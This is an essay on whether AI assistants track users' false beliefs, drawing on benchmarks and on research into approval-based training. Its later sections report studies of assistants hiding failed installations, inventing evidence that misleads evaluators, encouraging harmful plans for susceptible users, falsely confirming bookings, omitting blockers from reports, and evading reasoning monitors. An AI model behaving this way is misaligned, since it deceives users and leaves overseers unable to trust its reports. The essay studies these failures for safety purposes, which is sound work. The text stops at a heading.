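An assistant mostly deals with the beliefs of the person it is talking to. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur et al., 2024) introduced KaBLE, a test with 13,000 questions in 13 tasks. In one task, the user states a belief and then asks whether they hold it, in the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The correct answer is yes whether or not X is true.

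The published study, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, covered 24 models, and all of them had trouble with false beliefs. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 64.4% when beliefs were false, and DeepSeek R1's fell from over 90% to 14.4%. Models did better with other people's beliefs (80.7% in the 2024 version of the study) than with the user's (54.4%).

R1's errors in KaBLE are more likely to come from treating the question as a request to check the claim, as other models also seem to do, than from an inability to represent a false belief. R1 correctly answered 97.3% of the awareness questions in SimpleToM, which are harder because the stories never say what anyone knows. In KaBLE, the user has just stated the belief. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts* (2026) supports this explanation. It found that fact-checking can interfere with confirming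 a belief and that the wording of the belief affects how well models handle it.

In Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief*, James Zou, who led the study, imagines telling ChatGPT that he believes people use only 10% of their brains and then asking what fraction he believes they use. In his example, ChatGPT replies that the 10% figure is a myth and doesn't answer the question. Zou argues that good advice depends on acknowledging what the person believes, even if it is false.

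Correcting a false belief is often useful, and the Python user would benefit from hearing that the package is already installed. But if the user later asks the assistant to explain in a bug report why they reinstalled the package, the assistant would have to write that the user thought it was missing. An assistant that replaces the user's belief with the truth would get the explanation wrong, and it might also misjudge what the user will try next.

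### Which approach do language models follow?

How developers train a model does not settle which approach it follows. Pythia's initial training rewarded only text prediction and still produced attention heads that help separate beliefs from facts. But a model can have information about beliefs without using it. GPT-4o could model Mary's beliefs when answering that she knew nothing about the mold, then predict her behavior as if she knew about it.

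Reasoning models come closer to belief modeling when they write down what each person knows and then act on it. Ackerman's results suggest that recent models can also track and act on what each person knows without writing it down, at least in a game whose instructions make it obvious that knowledge matters. It's less clear how often they do so in ordinary work, where nothing in the request draws attention to what the user believes. The reminder experiments suggest that drawing attention to beliefs made a large difference for older models.

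Most of these tests also make the person's goal obvious. Mary wants edible chips, and the teammate wants the point. The model only has to work out what they know and then predict or choose an action. An assistant instead starts with a request and has to infer both the belief and the goal behind it. Zhu and colleagues' comparison includes results for the belief part of this task. GPT-4 identified 98% of false beliefs correctly when the story described what the character had seen, but only 53% when it had to infer the belief from what the character did. Newer models may well do better. BASIS, the benchmark of mistaken requests, is closer to what an assistant has to do.

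If training a model only to predict people can lead it to represent their beliefs, training it on approval may do so too. A user's rating depends on what the user notices, so a model that represents what users notice can predict their ratings more accurately. Developers who try to build a simple approval predictor could end up with a system that models users' beliefs and uses this information to get better ratings.

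## Acting on instructions that rest on a false belief

The Python user's request to "reinstall the package" is easy to understand because it names one action and one package and includes everything an installer would need. It fails only because the package is already installed, so an assistant can interpret the words perfectly and still not help.

### How a mismatch differs from an unclear request

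An instruction is ambiguous when its words fit several actions but the speaker means only one. If the error message named two packages, "reinstall it" would be ambiguous. An instruction is underspecified when it leaves out something that affects the result, such as which version of a package to install. In both cases the user could often supply what is missing.

In a belief-reality mismatch, the user has the facts wrong and so can't supply what is missing. Ruan and colleagues count a false belief as a mismatch only if it matters to the task. A user who is wrong about when the package came out has a false belief but no mismatch, since the date doesn't affect the repair.

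The distinction matters most when an assistant asks a question. Asking "Which version should I reinstall?" would resolve an underspecified request. The Python user can answer it too, but the program will still fail, because the assistant is still assuming that reinstalling is the right thing to do. In this case, the assistant needs to ask about the user's belief or goal.

One request can have several of these problems at once. For example, a user who doesn't know about the second environment also won't say which environment to use.

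### Words as one more action in a plan

Inverse planning, which earlier sections applied mostly to movements, also works for instructions. Speaking is an action that a person chooses to reach a goal, so the system can infer which goals would have made the person's words a sensible choice.

Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, tested this in a maze where a human player and a robot work together to reach one of four colored gems. Some gems are behind locked doors, and each door needs a key of its own color. The model treats the pair as a single agent with one goal g and one joint plan π. Its formula is

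P(g | u, actions) ∝ P(g) · P(u | π_g) · Π P(a | π_g)

where u is the instruction, π_g is the plan for goal g, and the product runs over the actions so far. To calculate P(u | π_g), the system works out the best plan for each gem and picks out the robot's important steps, such as unlocking a door. A version of GPT-3 then estimates how likely a person would be to express those steps in those words.

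In one maze, the player can walk straight to the green gem, while the other three gems are behind a red door and a blue door. The player says, "Can you unlock the blue door for me?" The player wouldn't ask this to get the green gem, which is reachable without help. The red gem is also a less likely goal because it is closer to the red door. That leaves the yellow and blue gems as the most likely goals, even though the instruction doesn't mention a gem.

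The researchers compared the model with 120 people, half of whom saw the instructions. Before anyone moved, the model gave the true goal an average probability of 0.64 with the instruction and 0.25 without it, the same as guessing at random among four gems. People gave it 0.51 with the instruction and 0.23 without it. Across all stages of the task, the model's estimates correlated at 0.965 with those of people who saw the instructions.

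### From inferring a goal to helping

The observer in that study only had to name the goal. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, turned the method into an assistant called CLIPS. It keeps a probability for each goal and the plan that goes with it, then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost:

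best action = argmin E[Q(s, a_human, a_assistant)]

Here Q is the estimated cost of reaching the goal after those actions, and E is the average over goals, weighted by their probability. If the player asks for a red door to be opened and there are two, CLIPS can choose the door that leads to both likely gems without first deciding which gem the player wants.

CLIPS must not count its own actions as evidence about the player's goal. For example, if it had stood still so far and treated this as part of the player's plan, it would infer that the player wants something that requires no help.

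In one test, the player asks for one red key but needs two to reach the red gem, and CLIPS picks up both. In a household simulator, a person puts three plates on a table and says, "Could you get the forks and knives?" The assistant has to infer that the person needs three of each.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared CLIPS with versions that used only the words or only the actions, and with literal listeners that ignored the player's goal. The "naive" literal listener picks any object that fits the words, while the "efficient" one picks whichever is quickest for it to deal with. They also tested GPT-4V, an early version of GPT-4 that could read images, and 100 people. These are the averages for 30 maze problems:

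| System | Probability given to the true goal | Share of chosen help that was right | Plan length (CLIPS = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| People | 0.67 | 0.83 | – |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 1.26 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 1.68 |
| Literal, efficient | – | 0.65 | 1.55 |
| Literal, naive | – | 0.58 | 1.54 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | – |

Using words and actions together worked better than using either alone. GPT-4V probably did poorly because it had trouble planning in a maze, and the model is too old for its result to show much about current models.

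The same calculation works for the Python user. After the request, the joint model of beliefs and goals gave a 92% probability that the user wanted a running program. Suppose the user had also rerun the program just before asking, and that 60% of people with that goal would do this, compared with only 10% of people who want a fresh install. If rerunning depends only on the goal, the probability rises to almost 99%.

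CLIPS would misinterpret this user. It allows for incomplete instructions, but its planner starts from the actual state of the world and has no variable for a player's false beliefs about it. No good plan for getting the program to run includes reinstalling a package that is already there, so CLIPS, like standard IRL, would lean toward inferring that the user wants a fresh install. The 2023 model has the same limitation because it models the partners as a single shared mind and so can't represent one knowing something the other doesn't.

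### Testing assistants on mistaken requests

BASIS tests whether language models take a user's mistaken beliefs into account. Its 390 cases cover personal preferences (120), software engineering (100), education (100) and culture (70). In one culture case, a Western home cook tries to dissolve Chinese sesame paste in boiling water as if it were a stock concentrate. InternLM suggested adding egg yolk or cornstarch to bind the mixture. GPT-5 explained that the paste doesn't belong in the pot and described a better way to prepare it.

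Ruan and colleagues gave each model the user's observation and request, sometimes with 5 or 10 turns of earlier conversation. They withheld the user's belief and the actual state. In the separate condition, the model did three tasks in independent calls: inferring the user's belief, inferring the user's profile (background, expertise and preferences), and proposing a solution. The solution call was therefore an ordinary request for help. In the inference-guided condition, the model had to do all three in one call, inferring the belief and profile first and then using them in its solution.

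The scores below are the percentage of checklist points that each solution met, averaged here over the four domains with equal weight.

| Model | Separate, no history | Guided, no history | Guided, 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 24.4 | 37.5 | 68.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.6 | 37.9 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42.3 | 47.5 | 61.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19.6 | 31.2 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 13.8 | 15.7 | 42.3 |
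| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 5.5 | 11.2 | 28.5 |

The guided prompt raised every model's average score, and GPT-5.6-Sol gained the most, at 13.04 points. However, Claude Sonnet 5's score in the preferences domain fell from 31.9 to 27.5. These results resemble those in SimpleToM, where models often identified what a character believed but used that information only after a reminder.

Ordinary step-by-step prompting did not have the same effect. With it, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 26.0, less than two points above its score in the separate condition, and Qwen3.8-27B scored 20.7, about one point above. *MindPower* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), an earlier robotics benchmark, found a similar difference at a much lower level of performance. GPT-4o watched videos of people at home and proposed helpful actions. Its action accuracy was 2.91% when it worked through perceptions, beliefs, desires and intentions,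 and 0.90% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

To test whether just any extra information about a user would improve the answers, Ruan and colleagues gave models the correct belief and profile for some cases, and a belief and profile taken at random from a different case for others. Correct information generally improved solutions, while shuffled information lowered the average score of every model tested, so the content of the belief matters. However, a correct description of the user's mistake is also a strong hint about where the real problem lies, and the control doesn't separate the benefit of that hint from the benefit of understanding the user.

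The conversation history helped far more than the guided prompt. This also has two possible explanations, because the history contains evidence about both the user's belief and the task. Belief scores rose more slowly than solution scores. On preferences, ten turns of history raised GPT-5.6-Sol's belief score from 42 to 67 and its solution score from 29 to 78. A model can apparently find a good solution with only a rough idea of what the user believes.

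Ruan and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning on the same kind of case. The solution counted for 40% of the reward, the belief and the profile for 25% each, and the format for 10%. With ten turns of history, the model's solution scores rose by 8 to 11 points in each domain. In one example, a developer blamed a failed database connection on wrong certificate paths. The original model tried to fix the paths, while the trained one found that the program wasn't passing on its security settings.

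### How far to trust the scores

A language model wrote the beliefs, requests and conversations in BASIS, starting from existing datasets. Another model scored them for plausibility and consistency, and low-scoring cases were revised. The final cases seem reasonable, since human raters gave them averages between 4.26 and 4.38 out of 5, but invented users may reveal their mistakes more clearly than real users do.

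Models also did the grading. One wrote a checklist for each case, and Qwen3.8-27B judged which points an answer met. On 300 sampled answers, its accuracy against human experts' scores was 83% to 87%. Qwen3.8-27B was also one of the models under test, though its answers didn't score highest. The instructions for writing checklists also required answers to refute any misconception explicitly. Asking a model to write about the user's belief makes such a refutation more likely, so some of the gain may come from mentioning the mistake rather than solving the problem better.

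The biggest limitation of BASIS is that every case contains a mismatch, so an assistant that assumed all users were wrong could do well on it and still be very frustrating to use.

### What coding agents did with flawed instructions

The study of real coding sessions avoids some of these problems, because the users were real and human engineers did the labeling. Of the 47 flawed opening instructions in the 100 sessions, 24 were only incomplete, 14 were only incorrect, and 9 were both. The 23 that contained something materially incorrect are closer to a belief-reality mismatch, although some of the incomplete ones also came from a limited view of the project.

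Following the instruction literally could achieve part of the task in 28 of the 47 flawed cases and could not meet the user's needs at all in the other 19. The agents still followed it literally in 22 cases. In 16, they asked a question but kept the user's mistaken framing, like the assistant that asks which version to reinstall. They recognized the gap and acted on it in only 9 cases (19.1%).

With so few cases, the true rate for sessions like these could plausibly be from about 10% to 33%. The count also doesn't separate newer agents from older ones. But the 16 misdirected questions are a useful warning for developers who measure how often an agent asks for clarification, because those sessions would look like successes by that measure.

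### Keeping a separate record of what people believe

If models have trouble applying beliefs they can infer, one solution is to store those beliefs outside the model's free-form reasoning. In *UserHarness*, Qian, Liu and Ji (2026) built a system that goes through a story event by event and records the actual situation, along with what each character could observe, now believes and does. A character who misses an event keeps their old belief.

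On five theory-of-mind benchmarks, UserHarness averaged 95.94% with Claude Opus, compared with 82.43% for AutoToM. AutoToM used the older GPT-4o, so the difference isn't due to the method alone. It is fairer to compare results from the same model. GPT-5.4 went from 72.61% when answering directly to 95.64% with UserHarness, and Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest model in the comparison, went from 50.73% to 92.29%.

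These results show that careful bookkeeping solves most such stories, but they are weaker evidence of understanding people. A version with hand-written rules and no language model averaged 75.63%, with a perfect score on one benchmark and 6.75% on another. Qian and colleagues conclude that some of these benchmarks may overstate models' theory of mind. The stories also describe who saw what, whereas an assistant rarely has a record of everything its user has seen. UserHarness only has to answer questions, while an assistant also has to help its user.

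*MindHelper* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) places a robot in simulated homes where it has to correct false beliefs or complete unstated goals, but only when someone needs help. In one scene, David is wrong about where an apple is. The robot does nothing as long as the mistake doesn't affect him. When he looks for the apple and can't find it, the robot fetches it from the refrigerator.

The MindClaw system keeps a table of where each object is and where each person thinks it is. A component called the trigger reads the table and decides whether to update it, reason about someone's beliefs, act or do nothing. MindClaw stepped in at the right time in about 36% of the episodes that required help, while no other model exceeded 12.05%. It completed the task in 14.36% of episodes with the belief table and in none without it, compared with 3.80% for GPT-5.4.

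That is still a failure rate of over 85%, in homes much simpler than real ones. The researchers also scored models on staying silent, which BASIS does not, and almost every model did well, but some only because they hardly ever acted. OneThinker, for example, got a perfect score for silence by staying silent in every episode. A fair test has to include both people who need correcting and people who don't, and report the two results together.

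### Comply, correct, ask or override

Finding a mismatch doesn't settle what to do about it. The assistant in the Python example has at least four options.

| Response | If the user wants the program to run | If the user wants a fresh install |
|---|---|---|
| Comply: reinstall the package | The error returns | The user gets what they asked for |
| Correct: explain that the package is in another environment | The user can ask for a switch | The user can repeat the request |
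| Ask: "Do you want a fresh copy, or just a working program?" | The right action follows after a short delay | The right action follows after a short delay |
| Override: switch environments and report only that the problem is fixed | The program runs, but the user still misunderstands the error | The user doesn't get a fresh copy and may not find out |

The best choice depends partly on how likely the assistant is to be wrong and how bad a mistake would be. The joint model gave about an 8% chance that the user wanted a fresh install. If asking always reveals the goal, the assistant should ask when acting on the wrong goal would be more than about 13 times as bad as interrupting the user with a question. Switching environments is easy to undo, so asking may not be worthwhile here, but it almost certainly would be if the fix involved deleting files.

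CLIPS can't make this comparison. Its rule for choosing actions assumes the uncertainty about the goal will disappear after the next step, so it assigns no value to asking. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave clarifying questions to future work.

The assistant also learns more about what the user wants by correcting the false belief. Suppose the assistant explains where the package is, and the user believes it but still asks for a reinstallation. With the numbers used earlier, the probability that the user wants a fresh install rises from about 8% to about 79%. A system that models beliefs should then comply, because the false belief no longer explains the request.

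### The objection to silent reinterpretation

Overriding the request gives the Python user a working program with no questions, but the user may never learn that the assistant did something other than what they asked. The Lunar Lander assistance worked somewhat like this, replacing players' button presses with ones that did what the players seemed to intend. The players felt more in control, but they could see the spacecraft respond immediately.

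In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) showed mathematically that when a person is not perfectly rational, a robot that infers and acts on the person's preferences can always do better than one that follows orders literally. This advantage shrinks if the robot has the wrong model of how rational the person is or of which features of the outcome the person cares about. They suggest that robots should decide intelligently when to obey but err on the side of obedience.

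A missing feature could easily cause trouble in the Python example. The user may keep the two environments separate on purpose because another project depends on one of them. An assistant that considers only whether the program runs would switch environments and count this as a success. The inferred belief could also be wrong, as with the user who suspects damaged files.

Another objection applies even if the assistant is right. People have some claim to decide how to pursue their own goals, and they can't do so if someone changes the method without telling them. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* (March 2026) appeals to human autonomy to explain why its models follow instructions and don't decide which ones to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society. That argument concerns disagreements about values. A user who is wrong about where a package is has no such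 disagreement with the assistant and would probably welcome the correction. But an assistant that mistakes a considered choice for a factual error would override the user's values without meaning to.

OpenAI wrote in its October 2026 update that models should use good judgment when their instructions don't explicitly address a situation. An instruction that addresses the situation but rests on a false belief is a harder case.

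### Saying what the system thinks the user believes

The assistant could address these objections by telling the user what it has inferred. For example, it could say, "You may be thinking the package is missing, but it's installed in another environment. I can switch to that one, or reinstall if you want a fresh copy." This keeps most of the benefit of the inference and lets the user reject it. It also corrects the false belief, so the user is less likely to make the same request after the next error.

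*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar system for a robot arm on a wheelchair. If the user asks why the robot can't open a drawer, the robot may explain that it believes the drawer is already open. The user can accept this or reply that the drawer is closed, in which case the system overwrites the robot's record. In the second case, the robot has the false belief, and it would have had no way to find out if the system had silently assumed the user was confused.

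Their method lets users correct facts about the current scene, such as whether a drawer is open, but teaching the robot a new object or skill often requires an expert. There is a similar limit when an assistant states a belief about a user, because the user can reject it only if they can tell that it is wrong. The wheelchair user can look at the drawer, but the Python user made the original mistake because nothing on the screen pointed to a second environment. They may therefore accept a confident explanation even if it is false. The assistant can reduce this risk by showing its evidence, such as the package's location and the environment the program is using, and giving the user a command to check both.

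## How training on approval rewards the exploitation of blind spots

A user who believes a confident but false explanation will probably rate it highly. One such rating does little harm, but the harm grows when developers train an approval model on many such ratings and then train an assistant to get the highest score it can from that model.

### From ratings to concealment

People can only rate what they believe happened, so two outcomes that look identical to a rater get the same rating on average, however much they differ in value. The Python user gives the same top rating whether the assistant repairs the program or makes it skip the missing package, because both remove the error message.

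Even an approval model that predicted those ratings perfectly would give the two outcomes the same score. More ratings of the same kind would only increase the model's statistical confidence in those scores.

Training pushes the assistant toward higher scores, which it can reach by doing better work or by making its work look better. The two can't be told apart from the score, so training reinforces whichever raises it more reliably. When improving the work is hard and making it look better is easy, training will often reinforce making it look better.

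The harm comes from this last step. A company could use the same approval model to forecast how many customers will be satisfied next month, and the forecast would be accurate and harmless. Shapira and colleagues' formula for RLHF shows the effect of optimization. Suppose an installation has failed, and the assistant can either report the error or delete it from the log. The starting model deletes it 1% of the time, and the approval model scores the clean log 2 points higher. If the penalty λ for drifting from the starting model is 2, the trained assistant deletes the error about 3% of the time. With the same approval model, lowering λ to 0.5 raises that rate to 36%, and lowering it to 0.25 raises it to 97%.

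### A hidden error in numbers

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes an assistant that installs software while the user sees only a log. The assistant has installed a graphics driver and may now try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics cards. By adding a short instruction to the installation command, it can discard any error messages. The log then shows the installation if it succeeds, but shows nothing if it fails.

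Suppose a successful installation is worth 10 to the user, a visible failure −5 and a hidden failure −6, since the user would also want to know about it. Not trying is worth 0. If the log contains nothing about CUDA, the assistant either never tried or failed and hid it. A rater who gives probability p to a hidden failure values the silent log at

p × (−6) + (1 − p) × 0 = −6p

Hiding a failure therefore scores higher than reporting it whenever −6p is greater than −5, that is, when p is below 5/6. Reporting the error scores higher only if the rater is more than 83% sure of a cover-up. A rater who thinks a cover-up is 50% likely values the silent log at −3, which is 2 points better than the −5 for an honest error message.

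This table compares the assistant's options when the installation succeeds half the time and p is 0.5.

| What the assistant does | True value | Value as the rater sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Tries, and reports any error | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−5) = 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Tries, and hides any error | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−6) = 2.0 | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−3) = 3.5 |
| Doesn't try | 0 | −3 |

The rater is already quite suspicious but still gives the highest rating to a policy of trying to hide any error, even though the best policy is to try to report it.

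The threshold falls as people's dislike of hidden failures grows. If a hidden failure were worth −10, training would favor hiding only when p was below one half. Lang and colleagues also trained a reward model on a simulated rater's choices and found that the resulting policy switched between hiding and reporting errors exactly at the threshold they had calculated.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

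The general version of the argument uses the return G(s), the total reward of a sequence of states s. The rater doesn't see s, only an observation o(s) such as a log. From this the rater forms a belief B, which gives a probability to each sequence s′ that might have produced the observation. Lang and colleagues call the resulting estimate the observation return:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o(s)) · G(s′)

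For the silent log, this is the −6p calculated above. The rater compares outcomes using Boltzmann's formula, but with G_obs in place of G. Standard RLHF treats the comparisons as based on G, so with unlimited comparisons it learns G_obs, up to an added constant that doesn't affect which policy is best. Users want a high J(π), the average of G when the assistant follows policy π, but training raises J_obs(π), the average of G_obs under that policy.

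The rater can err in either direction:

Overestimation: E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

Underestimation: E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

Averaging these over what a policy does gives E⁺(π) and E⁻(π). A policy shows deceptive inflation, relative to a reference policy, if raters both overestimate it more (a higher E⁺) and rate it more highly (a higher J_obs). In the table, hiding errors has an E⁺ of 1.5, because half the attempts fail and the rater overestimates each failure by 3. Reporting errors has an E⁺ of 0.

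A policy shows overjustification if it has a lower E⁻ and a lower J than the reference policy. It makes the rater less pessimistic about its behavior, but it performs worse overall. Lang and colleagues compare such a policy to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

Suppose the CUDA installation has only a 10% chance of success. Trying it openly is then worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−5) = −3.5 on average, so the assistant should not try. But if the rater is 90% sure that a silent log conceals a failure, the expected rating is −5.4 for not trying, −3.86 for trying and hiding any error, and −3.5, the true value, for trying and reporting any error. The assistant therefore learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail, to show that it isn't hiding anything.

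Theorem 4.5, the paper's main result, compares a policy that is best for the user but not the highest-rated with one that is the highest-rated but not best for the user. It assumes that observations are deterministic, meaning that the same state always looks the same to the rater, although different states may look alike. Under these conditions, the highest-rated policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the policy that is best for the user.

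The proof is short. A sequence can't be both overestimated and underestimated, so E⁺(s) − E⁻(s) always equals G_obs(s) − G(s). Taking averages gives

E⁺(π) − E⁻(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π)

The highest-rated policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the best policy, so the right-hand side is larger for it. The left-hand side must then be larger too, which requires more overestimation or less underestimation. More overestimation with a higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and less underestimation with a lower J is overjustification. In the table, hiding errors raises J_obs by 1 and lowers J by 0.5, so overestimation increases by 1.5.

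Both failures count as exploitation when they arise under the theorem's conditions. Overjustification counts even though it leaves the rater better informed, because the doomed attempt gets the higher rating only when the rater can't see that the assistant, in the other case, has sensibly left CUDA alone.

The theorem holds even if the assistant knows nothing about the rater. A system that has never represented a belief can find the hiding policy by trial and error, because the approval model's scores already reflect the raters' blind spots. Lang and colleagues extend the result to direct preference optimization, a common method that trains a language model on people's comparisons without building a separate reward model.

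The theorem also idealizes training. It describes the policy that would score highest after unlimited comparisons, but developers usually stop well before that and penalize drift from the starting model. It gives no estimate of how large the loss will be or how often raters' blind spots matter.

### Honest answers and predicted answers

Christiano makes a similar argument about systems that answer questions. He imagines training a system on questions that people can answer reliably, in the hope that it will also tell the truth about things they can't check. The system might learn to report honestly what it has worked out about the world, or it might learn to predict the answer a person would give, and it would do well in training either way.

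In the Python example, the question might be "Does the program work now?"

| What happened | What the user sees | Honest answer | Predicted user's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The repair failed | An error message | No | No |
| The repair succeeded | The right output | Yes | Yes |
| The program skips the missing package | No error message | No | Yes |

Training data that people can check comes from the first two rows. When a person's answer is right, it matches the honest answer, so these examples can't favor honesty over prediction, no matter how many are added. If the data also includes some examples from the third row with the user's mistaken label, those examples favor prediction, because the honest answer counts as an error.

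*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), by Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, calls the system that predicts people's answers a "human simulator". In the paper's example, an AI system runs a vault that holds a diamond, and it understands the vault far better than the owners, who have a camera on the diamond. A thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so that the diamond still appears in the picture. When asked whether the diamond is still there, a human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the picture and answers yes, even though the system's own model of the vault includes the theft.

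Better labels solve only part of the problem. The owners could install more cameras, investigate suspicious cases for weeks and train the system on their corrected answers. This would penalize a system that predicts what a person thinks at first glance, but not one that predicts what the investigators will conclude. That system's answers would still be wrong wherever the investigators are wrong.

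Christiano gives another reason why training might favor prediction. A system that already has to predict people for its other tasks can reuse that ability to answer questions, while honest answers may require it to learn to translate its own model of the world into human language. These two reasons show that success on checkable questions can't rule out a human simulator, but they don't show that training will produce one.

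A human simulator can involve both behavior prediction and belief modeling. It predicts the answer a person would give, but in an unfamiliar case this may require representing what the person believes. The simulator then models that belief accurately and repeats it as if it were true.

### What training did to human evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing to real people. The study used two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a difficult problem, and about 34 tests per problem determined whether the program was correct.

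For the reading task, the researchers trained two reward models, one on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on the general preferences of visitors to the website Chatbot Arena, who had compared pairs of replies. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model for the programming task. A pilot study had shown that evaluators mostly ran a couple of simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, close to the correlation of 0.63 between different people's verdicts.

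The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program in Python. The readers had three minutes per question, and the students had ten minutes per program. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF. Approval rose in every case after RLHF, but correctness barely improved.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
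|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first row, the evaluators ended up wrong more often than chance. They don't seem to have become careless, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after RLHF and spent slightly longer on programs written by the trained model.

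The evaluators' comments help explain the result. On the reading task, the trained model supported its wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. On the programming task, its programs were harder to read, so the student evaluators relied more on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, but its mistake was easy to find.

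A control experiment suggests that the reward was the cause. When Wen and colleagues kept the training method the same but rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often.

The effect may be larger or smaller in current systems. The models had only 7 billion parameters, and the evaluators worked under tight time limits. A more capable model might earn approval more easily by being right, but it might also make mistakes that are harder to spot.

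### Singling out susceptible users

Paid evaluators usually tell a model nothing about themselves, so it can only learn tricks that work on evaluators in general. Users reveal much more in conversation. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied what happens when a model trains directly on users' ratings. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training, in rounds. In each round, the model talked to users simulated by other language models, received positive and negative ratings, and learned from them.

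One of their settings closely resembles the hidden error. A user asks the model to book a ticket, the booking tool fails, and the user can't see the failure. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error. During training, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, carry on as if nothing had happened, or suggest that the trip might be a bad idea.

In another setting, simulated users told the model about harmful plans, such as going back to drugs. At first, every user rewarded encouragement, and the model learned to encourage the plans. In a more realistic version, only some users rewarded encouragement, and short descriptions hinted at which ones, for example by suggesting that the person was gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate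 advice. It did the same when the descriptions didn't hint at gullibility, as long as something else in them distinguished the two groups.

A developer who looked only at overall satisfaction would miss this behavior, because satisfaction would rise. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also failed to detect it, showing no difference between the original model and the one trained with 2% susceptible users.

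Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in safety data had little effect on the harmful behavior, even when it made up 75% of the training data, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. With this filter, the booking model stopped lying about whether bookings had succeeded. But the filter had blind spots too, and the model learned to talk users out of booking at all, which the filter was less likely to catch.

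These experiments show what training can do when some users reward harmful behavior, but they don't measure how many real users would reward it. The researchers wrote the instructions that made the simulated users susceptible, and they acknowledge that some of the feedback was unrealistic. The failed booking example depends least on these assumptions, because anyone who can't see the tool's output could believe a false confirmation. But many real users would find out within a day or two that they had no ticket, and ratings collected after that would count against the lie.

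### Approval in deployed systems

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it a few days later. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily, sometimes validating their doubts or encouraging impulsive decisions. The following month, OpenAI wrote that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

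OpenAI's tests had not caught the problem. The standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results. Those results depended partly on user approval, which had also helped cause the problem.

This case is harder to interpret than the experiments because the update included several changes at once, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery came from users' ratings. Some users may also have simply enjoyed the praise. The flattery exploited a blind spot to the extent that people rated replies highly because they didn't realize the advice was bad.

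More recent models have a problem that looks more like the hidden error. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), the two models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention what had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a page on this behavior under the heading "Blocker Deception".

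A user who reads only the final report can't tell that a file was missing, and would probably rate the report higher if it didn't mention the problem. That makes training on approval one plausible cause of the omissions. An automatic grader that checks only whether a result exists could also reward them. The new models also use fewer words to do their work, and shorter reports may leave more out. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions, so the models can often report an obstacle when something prompts them to.

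Developers also can judge a model only by what they observe. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the system card's findings that Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than its predecessor and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz expects test results to become more misleading over time, so he takes similar scores as a sign that developers are losing ground. That may be too pessimistic about any particular score, but a model that behaves better when it recognizes a test will look safer to its developers than it is.

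### Raters who see everything

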